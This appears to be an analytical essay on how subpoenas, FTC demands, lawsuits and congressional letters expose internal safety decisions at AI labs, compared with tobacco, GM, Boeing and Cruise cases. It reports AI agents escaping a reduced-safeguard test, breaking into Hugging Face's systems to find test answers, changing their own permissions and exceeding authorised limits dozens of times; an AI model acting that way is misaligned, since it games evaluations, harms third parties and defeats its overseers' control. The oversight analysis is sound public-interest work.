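Alabama wrote some of its requests in pairs, and the second request in each pair covers only what OpenAI names in its answer to the first. Request 8 tells OpenAI to identify the people who raised concerns, and Request 9 covers documents about the concerns those people raised. If OpenAI leaves someone out of its answer to Request 8, Request 9 doesn't cover her emails. Requests 5 and 6 work the same way. OpenAI must describe the safety measures it "implemented" for the test and then produce documents about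 those measures, which leaves out any measure that someone proposed and a manager rejected. Two broader requests partly fill the gap. Request 2 covers all documents about the test that led to the intrusion, and Request 14 includes concerns that OpenAI lacked proper rules or oversight.

None of the 16 requests is directly about who approved the test or who decided to run it with reduced safeguards. Those people should appear in the answer to Request 1, among everyone "involved" in the testing, but OpenAI doesn't have to explain what each person did. Under the subpoena's definitions, identifying a meeting means giving its date, place and attendees, but none of the requests requires OpenAI to identify one. The definitions probably came from a template, as did the sworn statement at the end, which still has "2025" printed in the space for the date.

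The technical instructions may prove more useful than some of the requests. OpenAI must hand over every earlier version of each document, the speaker notes with each slide deck, and data showing who received a blind copy of an email and when someone last edited a file. In the invented system card example, these instructions would produce the draft that mentioned both test runs. They would probably still miss the chief executive's remark on the way into the meeting. Alabama defines communications to include spoken discussions, but it never asks OpenAI to recount a conversation, and the company can't hand over a remark that nobody wrote down.

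Alabama also asked for far more than it can have expected to get in 25 days. Request 7 covers "all materials" relating to the unreleased model, which, taken literally, could include a large share of OpenAI's research at the time. Requests this broad usually lead to negotiation. On September 16, two days after the deadline, Robertson said on CBS News that her office "certainly hadn't received everything that we sought" (Knowles 2026, *Katherine Robertson*). OpenAI may have been resisting, or the two sides may have agreed that it would hand over the material in stages. Robertson didn't describe any documents her office had received.

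### California's count and the FTC's silence

California's investigation led to a public result much sooner, a lawsuit that Attorney General Rob Bonta filed on November 16. He had served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The subpoena sought more detail about the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they pose, writes Duball in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

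The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested in a flawed environment, and without proper oversight, models it knew to be dangerous. The state blames a culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety. It makes these allegations "on information and belief," which means it thinks they are true but may not have first-hand knowledge of them.

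The state also alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times" during testing, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). This is better evidence than a prosecutor's view of the company's culture, because Bonta's office knows what OpenAI told it. The number is still hard to interpret. The state's press release gives it as "at least 80", and Bonta spoke of "80 known incidents" in a statement quoted in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026). More importantly, losing control could mean anything from an agent opening a forbidden website to an attack lasting days.

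It is also unclear whether the subpoena produced the number. OpenAI might have volunteered it, or reported the incidents under a state law. Duball reports that on the day Bonta served the subpoena, OpenAI announced that it had notified 100 outside organisations about its models' "misaligned activity". Anyone following the story already knew that July's intrusion was one of many incidents, but California added a count of the times OpenAI itself believed it had lost control.

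California's complaint also alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. Ignoring the signs would have been a decision about risk, and messages or minutes may show why staff made it, whereas missing them would have been a monitoring failure. Bonta's lawyers can use discovery to find out which happened.

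A state can also finish an investigation without publishing the evidence. Bonta's office spent about 18 months investigating OpenAI's restructuring before accepting the commitments of October 2025. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) mentions a "robust investigation" and "extensive negotiations". The public got the concessions, including one on safety, but could not check the investigation itself.

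The FTC has revealed even less about its current inquiry. According to *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026), an official confirmed on September 30 that the agency was investigating all three. Curi reported that the October 14 demands covered marketing materials and privacy policies as well as security incidents and safeguards. The marketing materials would help the FTC build a deception case.

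That description of the demands came from one unnamed person. An FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency had sent them but declined to say more, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). OpenAI promised to "engage constructively with the FTC", according to Stanciuc's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (2026). The company had used almost the same words about the states in June.

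On October 26 the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A spokesperson told Curi that individuals at other AI companies had received similar demands, but didn't name them. The witnesses may recall conversations that nobody wrote down, but the agency would normally keep any transcripts of their testimony confidential unless it sued.

### Letters that a lab can ignore

On August 10, ten days before Alabama issued its subpoena, 29 House Democrats sent Altman 23 questions about the same intrusion. They couldn't compel OpenAI to reply, but they asked it to answer by August 24 and to publish its logs of the incident. They also wrote to Anthropic that month.

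Several questions in the letter published by Rep. Casar's office (2026) are better aimed at internal decisions than anything in Alabama's subpoena. The members asked whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned of such an incident, what OpenAI did about any warning, and why that wasn't enough. They also asked how OpenAI had classified the models under its Preparedness Framework, who classified them and when, and whether the required safeguards were in place before the test began. Altman had said in a podcast interview that OpenAI paused training after the incident, so they asked which models the pause covered and, if training had resumed, why the company thought that was safe.

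In Question 22, the members wrote that in February 2026 OpenAI released a model it had designated as high risk for cybersecurity, without certain safeguards that its own framework prescribed. They wrote that OpenAI justified this by saying the model couldn't act independently over long periods, but acknowledged the same month that it lacked robust tests of that ability. This closely resembles the example of the invented lab that relied on its second test score. A good answer would show how OpenAI's leaders justified relying on the absence of an ability they couldn't measure well.

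The members also asked how many times in the past year a model had gone outside its authorised limits, and how many of those events OpenAI had disclosed to anyone. Three months later, California published its count of 80 after an exchange with OpenAI in which the state did have subpoena power. The number the members asked for might differ from California's, since their definition included things like a model changing its own permissions.

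Alabama also started with a letter. Earlier in August, it joined other states in writing to OpenAI to demand that the company stop the kind of tests that led to the intrusion until it could run them safely (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026). Then it sent its subpoena. The House Democrats could not issue a subpoena in August, but their party won both chambers in the November elections and will take over that power when the new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027.

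*Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) is a running list of the technology investigations that lawmakers have said they'll pursue. In late November much of the attention was on Nvidia, which makes the chips that most labs use. Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming Speaker of the House, promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of the company, and Senator Andy Kim wanted its chief executive to testify under oath. Three signers of the letter to OpenAI, Greg Casar, Becca Balint and Suhas Subramanyam, also reacted to the Nvidia news.

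An investigation of chip exports probably won't reveal much about how a lab tests its models, and it could use up committee time. Still, the letter's signers called for oversight hearings and a full investigation of the July intrusion. If a committee chair agrees, the 23 questions could become the first draft of a subpoena.

### What lawsuits have brought into the open

Musk's case against OpenAI was about whether Altman and others had abandoned the company's nonprofit mission. Safety came up because it was relevant to that mission and to whether colleagues could trust Altman. Murati testified that she didn't believe Altman's account of why a new model could skip the internal safety board. Her testimony is probably the best example so far of a compulsory process producing evidence about an internal risk decision.

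The case also exposed a dispute that led up to the board's brief removal of Altman in November 2023. In an October 2025 deposition, OpenAI co-founder and former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever testified that he had written a 52-page memo for the company's independent directors. In it he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He sent it as a disappearing email because he feared it would leak. Without the lawsuit, outsiders might never have had his sworn account.

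Sutskever also testified that most of the screenshots in his memo had come from Murati. The memo therefore rests partly on what she had collected, so the two aren't fully independent witnesses. Without his answers under questioning, a reader might have taken the memo for independent evidence.

In May 2026 the jury took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late, Mealha reports, and Musk said he would appeal. Because the jurors decided the case on timing, they didn't need to decide whether Altman misled Murati about the safety board.

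Another group of lawsuits concerns people who came to harm after long conversations with ChatGPT. The best known is *Raine v. OpenAI*, which the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, filed in San Francisco in August 2025. The complaints make serious claims about the release of GPT-4o, the model Adam used, but lawyers write complaints before they can use discovery to obtain OpenAI's internal records, so they have usually had to rely on what their clients and the public already know. In *Raine*, the most detailed evidence was Adam's conversations with ChatGPT, which his parents found on his phone.

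The central claim about GPT-4o is that OpenAI squeezed months of safety tests into one week to launch before a rival Google product. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) makes this claim and adds that Altman personally overruled his safety team. Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman* reports that Florida's lawsuit makes both claims. NJBIZ's *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms* reports that most of roughly a dozen private cases include the claim about rushed testing.

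Repeating a claim in a dozen complaints doesn't by itself add evidence for it. The *Washington Post* reported the one-week test in July 2024, more than a year before the Raines sued. Employees told the paper that OpenAI planned its launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch. A member of the team that assesses catastrophic risks said that the testing had been "squeezed" and that this was "not the best way to do it", words that Florida repeats in its complaint. So the claim has some support, but it came from insiders talking to a reporter.

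Other evidence in the Lines complaint was public too. Jan Leike, who had led one of OpenAI's safety teams, posted the remark about safety taking "a backseat to shiny products" on social media when he left in May 2024. Altman's reply was also a public post, and OpenAI admitted on its own blog that GPT-4o gave overly supportive and insincere answers.

The claim that Altman overruled people who wanted more time for testing is the most important one for understanding how OpenAI makes decisions. Proving it would take an email, meeting minutes or a witness. Florida subpoenaed OpenAI before suing, so the state may have such a document. But private plaintiffs without subpoenas had already been making the same allegation, so its appearance in Florida's complaint doesn't show that the state found new evidence. If one of these cases reaches trial, the lawyers will have to produce more evidence than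 the *Post* article.

### Why OpenAI and Anthropic?

In October 2026, Anthropic warned investors in the filing for its planned IPO that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny. On the day Anthropic began presenting itself to investors, the FTC confirmed that it was demanding testimony from the company's executives. Curi thought this appeared to bear out the warning.

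Some evidence supports that. The FTC's spokesperson named Anthropic but not the other companies. According to Mealha, the Trump administration had also told Anthropic earlier in the year to restrict two of its models abroad on national security grounds. But OpenAI received at least eight of the nine sets of demands in the table, while Anthropic is known to have received three, one of them about its investors. Companies also have good legal reasons to list every plausible risk in a share filing, because investors can sue over omissions. Officials also had a specific complaint about Anthropic. Curi reported that in early October a government task force, co-chaired by the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, had responded to what it called the company's "fraudulent" use of government systems.

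Publicity explains more of the pattern than any grudge. Florida and the group led by New York sent their subpoenas after reports of harm to ChatGPT's users, and Alabama and California sent theirs after the July intrusion. The FTC's current investigation is a partial exception, because an official told Capelouto and Gold that it began before the intrusion. Attorneys general are usually elected, which gives them a reason to choose cases that voters have heard of. Robertson was the Republican nominee for attorney general of Alabama when she discussed the OpenAI subpoena on national television.

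This leaves large gaps in what compulsory demands can reveal about the industry. Google and xAI received the FTC's questions about companion chatbots, but the agency didn't name either of them in October 2026. Investigators might never contact a lab whose models had escaped from tests without breaking into anyone's computers, or a lab that had an incident and kept quiet. Alabama took the wording of two of its requests from OpenAI's blog post, and it would have had less to ask a company that had published nothing.

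## What have compelled records revealed in other industries?

When lawyers and officials sent compulsory demands to tobacco, car and aircraft companies, the demands worked best at showing what people inside the companies knew and when they knew it. They did much less to prevent harm, because in each of the four cases below, people had died or been seriously injured before an outsider asked for the relevant information.

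| Case | What outsiders believed at first | What brought the records out | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | Smoking causes cancer, but the companies might honestly doubt it | A leak, then lawsuits by states | Almost four years from Minnesota's lawsuit to its settlement |
| General Motors' ignition switch | Some small cars stalled, which was more a nuisance than a danger | One family's lawsuit | Two years and eight months from the lawsuit to the recall |
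| Boeing's 737 MAX | The pilots or airlines might be to blame | A House committee's requests and a criminal investigation | Eighteen months from the second crash to the committee's final report |
| Cruise's driverless car | The car hit a woman and stopped | Regulators' questions, an internal inquiry and a criminal investigation | Three weeks to a suspension, thirteen months to a criminal settlement |

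### Tobacco and the price of a settlement

The US Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer in men, so nobody needed a subpoena to learn that cigarettes kill. But outsiders couldn't prove how much the manufacturers knew about the harm while they were denying it. In April 1994, the heads of seven tobacco companies swore to a House subcommittee that they didn't believe nicotine was addictive.

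The first large set of papers to undermine that testimony came from a leak. A paralegal had copied files belonging to Brown & Williamson, one of the seven companies, and in May 1994 some of them reached Stanton Glantz, a professor of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). Glantz (2025), in *ABC Day One story on tobacco industry documents available here*, puts that first collection at 1,381 documents, or about 9,000 pages. In one 1963 memo, the company's top lawyer wrote, "We are, then, in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug."

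Minnesota and the insurer Blue Cross and Blue Shield sued the industry that August, and the two sides spent much of the case fighting over documents. The companies claimed privilege for a huge number, including scientific work they had routed through their lawyers. Minnesota relied on the crime-fraud exception, which removes privilege when a client uses a lawyer's help to commit a crime or fraud. A court-appointed official sorted the disputed papers into categories and checked samples, and Judge Kenneth Fitzpatrick then ordered the companies to hand over about 39,000 documents. The companies appealed as far as the US Supreme Court, which refused to intervene. A House committee that had subpoenaed the same papers put them online in April 1998.

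A frontier lab that sent its safety debates through lawyers would be relying on the same attorney-client privilege. An investigator could overcome that privilege, but Minnesota first had to persuade a judge, without the documents it was seeking, that there was good reason to suspect fraud.

The states that sued the tobacco companies made publication of the companies' confidential papers a condition of settling. In lawsuits of this kind, the other side often has to return or destroy such papers when the case ends. Minnesota's settlement in May 1998 gave the public access for ten years to two depositories, one in Minnesota and one in Guildford, England, according to *The "Ultimate Prize" for Big Tobacco*. That November, 46 states signed a wider settlement that required the companies to put documents on the internet and keep adding to them until 2010, according to *Analysis of a tobacco vector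 and its actions in China*.

The tobacco companies initially supplied 40 million pages, which state attorneys general passed to the UCSF Industry Documents Library. By July 2024 the tobacco collection held 100.9 million pages (Glantz, 2024, *UCSF releases 350k more JUUL documents bringing total to over 2.2 million*).

The archive was useful for much more than finding out what executives knew about cancer. Companies had done a good deal of research that they never meant to publish, and *A framework for developing an evidence-based, comprehensive tobacco control program* notes that much of the evidence on the toxicity of second-hand smoke comes from their files. Two researchers used the Guildford papers to study cigarette smuggling into China. British American Tobacco's internal sales figures would have revealed little on their own, but the researchers compared them with official import figures,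 found large gaps, and concluded that the company used "transit" as a code word for smuggled cigarettes.

Even the tobacco archive is incomplete. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report* lists drafts of presentations to a scientific panel that three companies still withheld as privileged or confidential. Companies also destroyed documents, so *Tobacco industry issues management organizations* treats its findings as conservative. Japan Tobacco didn't sign the 1998 settlement, so it never had to open its files in the same way.

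### A new switch with an old part number

The Chevrolet Cobalt, a small car made by General Motors (GM), had an ignition switch that turned too easily. A jolt or a heavy key ring could move it out of the "run" position, which shut off the engine and disabled the airbags. GM's engineers knew about the stalling from the time the car went on sale, but they didn't consider it a safety problem. Anton Valukas, a lawyer GM later hired to find out what went wrong, told the Senate that the engineers who investigated the stalling in 2004 and 2005 hadn't understood that the airbags would fail too (*Testimony of Anton R. Valukas*, 2014).

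Brooke Melton, a 29-year-old nurse in Georgia, died in March 2010 after her Cobalt lost power. Her family hired Lance Cooper, a lawyer with a handful of staff, who sued GM in June 2011. According to a profile in Claims Journal (2014), Cooper first asked about the power steering, because GM had recalled the car for a steering fault, but turned to the ignition after data from the car's black box suggested that the whole car had lost power. GM sent some documents in January 2013 and more after a judge overruled its objections the following month. Cooper eventually received more than 32,000 pages, and his firm questioned about 30 people under oath, including a dozen GM engineers.

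The most important evidence was the switch. Cooper's engineering expert took several switches apart and found that GM's supplier had changed the parts inside after Melton's car was built, which made later switches harder to turn by accident. Ray DeGiorgio, who led the switch's design, testified that he knew nothing about a change and had never authorised one. WTOP reports that GM had produced no record of a change, even under a court order. After the recall, GM released a document showing that DeGiorgio had approved the change in 2006, according to Claims Journal (2014). Cooper accused him of lying under oath and GM of concealing evidence. GM denied concealing anything.

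DeGiorgio had kept the old part number when he approved the new switch, so GM's safety staff spent years wondering why older Cobalts had such different accident data from newer ones with supposedly the same part. Valukas testified that they worked it out only after Cooper's expert had compared the switches for the lawsuit. GM settled with the Meltons in September 2013 for an undisclosed sum and announced the recall in February 2014, ten months after its staff understood what had happened.

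The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) then sent GM 107 questions on March 4, 2014, and gave it 30 days to answer under oath. NHTSA's *Special Order Directed to General Motors LLC* (2014) includes detailed engineering questions and a request for the complaint and every deposition of a GM employee in each related lawsuit. The agency was therefore using its legal powers partly to collect what private lawyers had already found.

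GM filed about 200,000 pages with NHTSA by the deadline and said it had answered nearly 65% of the questions, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *GM files documents to NHTSA. 200K pages related to recall*. Autoblog (2014) reported that GM cited its internal investigation as a reason for not fully answering others. NHTSA fined GM $7,000 for each day it was late, which would come to about $2.6 million over a year. Under NHTSA's *Consent Order* that May, GM admitted that it had not reported the defect within the required five working days, paid the maximum penalty of $35 million, and agreed to hand over the internal report.

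That report, by Valukas, drew on interviews with more than 230 people and a collection of 41 million documents, far more than any outsider's demand had obtained. But GM had hired him, and critics thought the report favoured GM's leaders. The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, complained that he had left out material showing that senior managers regarded stalling as a safety defect. Cooper had read some of the files but couldn't discuss them freely, because a protective order barred him from sharing anything GM had marked confidential.

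NHTSA had also missed evidence that it didn't need to demand. In 2007 a Wisconsin state trooper sent the agency a report linking the switch to the failure of the airbags in a fatal crash. Two investigations commissioned by NHTSA reached the same conclusion, according to PBS's *Safety agency mishandled GM recall, House panel says*. The agency turned down a proposal to open an investigation because complaint figures for the Cobalt looked normal. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committee Report Details NHTSA Failures in GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2014) blames poor information sharing inside the agency and staff who didn't understand how modern airbags worked.

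### Boeing's files and Boeing's witnesses

Two new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, off Indonesia on October 29, 2018 and in Ethiopia on March 10, 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, a faulty sensor had triggered MCAS, new software that could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. On the Indonesian flight it did so more than 20 times. Some commentators blamed the pilots or the airlines' maintenance, though both captains had more than 5,000 hours on 737s.

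Crash investigators could establish that much largely from flight data, but the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee needed Boeing's files to find out why the company had designed the software that way and told pilots so little about it. The committee opened an investigation within days of the second crash. It sent 12 letters requesting records, held five hearings, conducted two dozen formal interviews and received about 600,000 pages from Boeing, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), airlines and others, according to its report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

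The chair who signed those letters could have issued a subpoena after a refusal, unlike the House Democrats who wrote to OpenAI in August 2026. Whistleblowers also contacted the committee with their own records.

The committee found that Boeing had planned to play down MCAS and had rejected a warning light for it. One of Boeing's test pilots had taken about ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly in a simulator, and he judged the outcome catastrophic. Files rarely record what a decision-maker didn't know, but interviews revealed that the chief engineer of the MAX programme had approved MCAS without fully understanding it.

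The most quoted messages came from Mark Forkner, then Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, who told a colleague in 2016 that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Boeing gave the messages to the Justice Department in February 2019, while the MAX was still carrying passengers. The FAA might not have acted on them then, but it didn't receive them until October.

Those messages also show the risk of reading chats literally. Prosecutors charged Forkner with fraud, his lawyers argued that he had been complaining about a malfunctioning simulator, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

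Most of the documents seem to have arrived well before the final report. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *Preliminary Investigative Findings* (2020), from that March, already gives the figure of 600,000 pages. The committee released the final report, written by its Democratic staff, on September 16, 2020, almost two years after the first crash. Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the certification had followed the rules.

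Boeing shareholders obtained board papers under a Delaware law that lets shareholders inspect a company's records. The papers suggested that no committee of directors had been responsible for aircraft safety before the 737 MAX crashes. In 2021 a judge allowed the shareholders to sue the directors.

### Cruise let the video speak for itself

Cruise, a driverless car company that GM controlled, is the most similar of the four to a frontier lab. Its product was an AI system, its staff argued on Slack, and it had to report accidents to regulators within a day.

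On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car ran over her and stopped. It hadn't detected that she was underneath, so it then pulled towards the side of the road and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise briefed several government agencies the next day. Its staff described the first collision but didn't mention the dragging. They tried to play a 45-second video that showed it, but poor internet connections probably stopped some officials from seeing that part. Cruise then sent NHTSA a written report that left out the dragging, even though the report was supposed to cover what happened after the crash as well as before it. NHTSA received the full video the same day, but Cruise didn't correct the written account in its ten-day report.

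California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) learned about the dragging from another agency. The DMV asked for footage from nine cameras, and on October 13 Cruise showed it a six-camera version without the angles that gave the clearest view. DMV officials insisted on the 45-second video, which Cruise uploaded that day. On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's permit to run driverless cars.

Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and its lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people. Cruise (2024) made the report public in January, after a state judge ordered it to file a copy. The lawyers found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the briefings, including some who gave them. Executives had been preoccupied with correcting news stories that blamed Cruise for the first collision. The chief executive had made a four-second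 clip that ended with the other car hitting the woman, although there is no evidence that regulators saw it.

Much of the detail came from Slack messages. While in a tense meeting with the DMV on October 16, one employee wrote to another that Cruise had shown officials the full video, "But they did not notice." Two people also told the lawyers that a colleague had been relieved the DMV hadn't asked about the dragging, but this evidence is weaker because both were repeating what someone else had told them.

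Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence so far didn't establish an intention to mislead regulators. Ten months later, federal prosecutors charged Cruise with giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. Cruise accepted responsibility and paid a $500,000 fine, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. In return, prosecutors agreed to drop the charge if Cruise met the terms of the deal for three years. A company may accept such a deal to avoid a trial, so the admission is slightly weaker evidence than a verdict. But unlike Quinn Emanuel, the prosecutors didn't work for Cruise, and they had interviewed witnesses and seen some privileged documents.

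The choice of client probably affected the scope of the inquiry too. In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, law professor Bryant Walker Smith (2024) points out that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but contains nothing about GM's, and notes that GM was also the firm's client. The evidence also had gaps. Cruise's system logged which employees had opened the accident database but not which photographs they looked at, and several contractors who had been at the scene didn't talk to the lawyers after Cruise laid them off.

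### Are private lawyers better at this than regulators?

Wendy Wagner, a law professor at the University of Texas, argued in *When All Else Fails* (2007) that lawsuits are sometimes better than regulation at forcing out information about dangerous products. A manufacturer knows far more about its product than anyone else and has good reasons to withhold bad news. Agencies have limited staff and legal authority, and the companies they regulate lobby them constantly. An injured person's lawyer can demand the company's records through discovery, and a share of the winnings can pay for a long search.

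The GM case closely fits Wagner's argument, except for the part about access. Cooper, working with a paralegal on one client's death, got further than NHTSA, a federal agency with a duty to find defects. But NHTSA already had the trooper's report and could have sent its special order years earlier. It lacked somebody with a strong reason to keep looking at this particular car, so the case best supports Wagner's point about incentives.

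Boeing and Cruise fit the pattern less well. Officials moved first in both cases because two Boeing crashes and a badly injured pedestrian in the Cruise case had given them enough incentive. Tobacco fits only after the first forty years of lawsuits. Smokers began suing in the 1950s, and the companies won almost every time until leaked papers and state governments with large budgets made the companies easier to beat.

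Diego Zambrano of Stanford argued more broadly in *Discovery as Regulation* (2020) that when Congress leaves the enforcement of a law to private lawsuits, as it often does, discovery does the job that subpoenas do for an agency. It forces out large amounts of information and deters misconduct across an industry, so judges who worry about its cost should also count these public benefits. The Melton case was an ordinary injury claim under state law, outside the category he concentrates on, but his reasoning extends to it fairly easily.

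Deterrence is the weaker half of his claim. Discovery can change how other companies behave only if they learn what it found or expect the same treatment. GM's settlement was confidential and much of the testimony was redacted, so a rival carmaker in late 2013 would have learned very little from the case. The Minnesota settlement was much more likely to change behaviour because anyone could read the documents.

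### The cases nobody remembers

People remember these four cases because somebody found something. If officials and lawyers sent 200 demands and five produced shocking records, anyone who studied only those five would conclude that compulsory demands nearly always work, even though only one in forty did.

The other 195 are hard to interpret. The company may have done nothing wrong, in which case the demand still provided some reassurance. But the request may have been too narrow, or someone may have deleted the file. Any of these could explain the FTC's silence about its 2023 demand to OpenAI.

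Confidential settlements create the opposite error by hiding some of the demands that succeeded. If GM had paid the Meltons and never recalled the car, few people would know that a lawsuit had revealed the changed switch. According to Claims Journal's profile, Cooper had already reached three other confidential settlements with GM since 2009 over alleged defects. Those cases may have turned up nothing important, or something nearly as bad. Nobody knows whether this secrecy hides more successes than the famous cases lead people to overestimate.

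Researchers also look where documents are easiest to find. *Who Has Used Internal Company Documents for Biomedical and Public Health Research* found that these documents are scattered and that no database indexes them, with tobacco as the main exception. Even in tobacco research, people read a tiny fraction of what is available. The study of the tobacco industry's lobbying groups used about 1,000 documents when companies had released over 47 million pages. Its researchers searched for particular organisations and followed the leads they found. That approach makes sense for reconstructing a story, but it is a poor way to learn what was typical.

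Hindsight causes a related problem. The trooper's 2007 report looks damning because he was right. To judge NHTSA fairly, one would have to know how many other reports it received that year wrongly blamed a part. The same applies to a lab engineer's chat message warning of disaster. Alabama's broad request for staff concerns at OpenAI could help, because in principle someone could count how many of the warnings came true.

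A fairer test of compulsory demands would take every special order that NHTSA sent over ten years, or every 6(b) study by the FTC, and record what each one added to public knowledge. The famous cases can't show how often such demands reveal something new, but one good example is enough to prove that a sworn answer can be false, or that a company's own safety staff can be unaware of a fact in its files.

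### What carries over to AI labs

In all four cases, investigators could check the company's account against other evidence. Cooper had the switches, crash investigators had flight recorders, and the DMV heard from another agency. An investigator looking into a lab needs similar evidence, such as an outside evaluator's results or server logs from a company that the lab's models broke into. Without it, a sworn statement that the lab ran only one test is very hard to challenge.

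This is harder with AI than with cars. Cooper's expert could get old and new switches and take them apart without GM's permission. Outsiders can send questions to a lab's public model, but they usually can't inspect how it works inside, and the lab may change or withdraw it at any time. If only the lab's staff use a model, outsiders can't even send it questions.

Wagner's argument also depends on an injured client. The families suing over ChatGPT are such clients, and their lawyers have good reason to look for proof that OpenAI rushed its safety tests. But a decision to accept a small risk of catastrophe may injure nobody for years. Until it does, no one can sue over it as the Meltons did, so there is no discovery and no lawyer has a financial reason to search. That leaves officials to demand the records, and they also tend to wait for an incident.

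The biggest difference between cars and AI models is how quickly they are replaced. In 2014, a discovery about a 2006 part was still useful because more than two million of the recalled vehicles were in the United States and GM could fix them. Labs often replace their leading models within months, so an investigation that took as long as the Melton case would probably end when hardly anyone still used the model it examined.

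Records of how people made a decision stay useful for longer. GM's committees passed the ignition problem from one to another for a decade, and a lab whose leaders overruled their testers on one model may well do it again on the next. An investigator who expects to be two years late should therefore focus more on who could stop a release and what happened when they tried than on the details of a particular system. This evidence also becomes outdated as labs rewrite their safety policies and senior staff leave.

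Officials can move faster, as they did with Cruise. The DMV suspended the company's permit 22 days after the accident, before any court case and with the facts still in dispute. Cruise couldn't run its service in California without that permit, so it had an urgent reason to answer questions. Within days it had hired lawyers to reconstruct what its staff had known. A frontier lab needs no comparable permit to release a model in the United States. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, which gives the Commission leverage closer to the DMV's.

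## What do labs disclose without a demand, and how reliable is it?

Frontier labs publish a good deal about safety without being ordered to. Alabama's lawyers took some of the wording of their subpoena from OpenAI's blog. Labs release system cards, incident posts and safety frameworks. A safety framework sets out which dangers a lab tests for and what it will do if a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which assess the overall danger its models pose.

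Some disclosure has been mandatory since January 1, 2026. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise how they assessed catastrophic risk and how far outside evaluators took part. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, one where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. A lab may redact trade secrets and passages that would weaken security if published, but it must keep the full text for five years, so the missing passages should still exist if an investigator subpoenas them.

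| Disclosure | In force | Who checks it | What a false statement can cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| System cards, risk reports and incident posts | By choice, apart from what SB 53 requires | Reviewers the lab invites, and outsiders who find contrary evidence | A deception case by the FTC or a state |
| SB 53 frameworks and reports | January 1, 2026 | California's Office of Emergency Services receives the confidential reports, and the attorney general can sue | Up to $1 million per violation |
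| New York's RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| EU code of practice | Legal duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | The European Commission's AI Office | A fine under the AI Act |
| Share filings | When a company offers shares to the public | Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and accountants for the finances | Lawsuits by investors, SEC penalties, and prosecution for deliberate lies |

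Hardly anyone checks labs' safety documents before the public reads them. California's SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith, but it doesn't provide for inspections to find them. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is very little for a company that raises billions. New York's law will be similar, but labs will have to report a safety incident within 72 hours, a shorter deadline than California's.

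The EU code of practice is voluntary, but signing it gives a lab a recognised way to show that it complies with the AI Act. Signatories send the AI Office a report on each of their most capable models, with much more detail than they have to publish. They also promise to report within five days any serious cybersecurity breach involving such a model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, while Meta refused.

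False statements in share filings carry the heaviest consequences. People who buy shares in a public offering can sue over a materially false statement in the company's registration document without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can be liable too, so several sets of lawyers review the document. However, these filings tend to describe risks in general terms. For example, a filing may disclose that a model could escape from a test but omit that an engineer had warned about it.

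### How the July intrusion came out

The July 2026 intrusion is the best case so far for checking what a lab tells the public voluntarily, because several outsiders had their own evidence. The models were being tested with reduced safeguards and no direct access to the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that they got out of the test environment, searched other companies' computers for the test's answers, and obtained a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face. They were trying to cheat on the test, and no human had told them to attack anyone.

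The first disclosure came from the victim, Hugging Face. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, described an attack by a system of AI agents and said the company didn't know which model was behind it. Hugging Face suggested that it was either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had defeated or an openly available one with no restrictions. Both guesses were wrong, although the company had more than 17,000 recorded events to study.

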